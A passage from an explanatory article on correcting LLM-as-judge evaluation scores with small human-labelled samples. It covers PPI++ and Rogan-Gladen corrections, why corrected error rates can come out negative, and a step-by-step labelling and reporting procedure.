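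Reusing labels does not solve the problem for PPI++. Fiedler proves that if PPI++ uses labelled responses from one system to produce an unbiased estimate for another, λ must equal 1/(s + c − 1), which reduces the formula to Rogan-Gladen. An evaluator who wants the precision of PPI++ therefore has to label responses from every system.

Separate labelled samples for each side of a comparison can still be too small. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a correction based on 48 labelled rows per side reduced an automatic difference of 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval that included zero. The study's main rater, which was a language model, had found a difference of 7.0 points. More labels would have narrowed the interval, but the correction would still have assumed that error rates measured on one set of rows applied to another.

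### Samples with few wrong responses

Strong systems cause a different problem, because a random sample of their responses contains few wrong ones. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, ran into this problem when measuring how often language models recommend items that are not in a catalogue. A judge decided whether each title matched a catalogue entry, and a person labelled 201 of them. Of the 43 labelled films, only three were missing from the catalogue. After a Rogan-Gladen correction, the estimated rate of missing films was negative for three of the four models. Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main result.

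The negative error rates come from the sensitivity, s, though Ravikumar attributes the failure to having only three labels for missing films. The formula gives an accuracy above 100%, and so a negative error rate, whenever the raw score is higher than s. The published counts imply that the judge wrongly rejected one of the 40 labelled films that were in the catalogue, or 2.5%. Because of that one film, the correction turned three of the four raw rates of missing films negative (0.6%, 1.2% and 2.0%), and only the fourth (2.7%) stayed positive. The three labels do leave the specificity almost unknown, since a judge that is right on all three could have a true specificity as low as 29%.

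Cutting such estimates off at zero only hides the problem. The interval is more informative because it shows how little one can conclude from the sample. An extreme raw score can even make correction impossible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported a 0% fault rate in a batch of an AI agent's work. The formula then gives zero or a negative number whatever the true rate is, so finding that rate requires human marks.

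If the judge agreed with every label in the sample, PPI would treat it as flawless, so Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary responses for each system, one false acceptance and one false rejection, and disclosing them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the accuracy and both error rates together, keeping the accuracy between 0 and 1 and restricting the error rates to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, a modest gain that was largest when labels were scarce.

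### A procedure for a few hundred labels

A team with one small judge, 300 human labels and up to three systems to compare could proceed as follows.

1. **Fix the judge.** Tune the prompt on other questions, then leave the model version, prompt and parser unchanged. Arawjo warns that adjusting the prompt after seeing disagreements in the labelled sample makes the judge look better than it is.
2. **Draw the questions at random.** People should mark every system's response to the same questions, without seeing the judge's verdicts. With three systems, 300 labels cover 100 questions. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per system and reports no corrected statistics below 15.
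3. **Count the errors for each system.** Put the verdicts in a two-by-two table and calculate s, c and ρ². If ρ² is below 0.2, report the human marks alone.
4. **Correct each score with that system's own labels.** Use PPI++ even if agreement looks high. In one of Arawjo's simulated cases, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced a false difference between equal systems in about 37% of tests, when the rate should have been 5%.
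5. **Calculate intervals for the scores and for the differences between them.** Keep all responses to the same question together. Fiedler uses the bootstrap for this, but Arawjo found most bootstrap intervals too narrow with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's free package, evalstats, chooses other methods for small samples.
6. **Label some responses from each new system.** Use old error rates with Rogan-Gladen only if the new labels give similar values of s and c, and treat a narrow lead as unproven even then.
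7. **Publish the raw and corrected scores together.** Include the intervals, the two-by-two tables, the method and the way the sample was drawn.

With a judge as good as the invented one and a true accuracy of 60%, 100 labels per system give each score a margin of error of about 6.4 points. Using all 300 labels on one system reduces its margin to about 4 points. A margin of 2 points would take about 940 labels per system, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.
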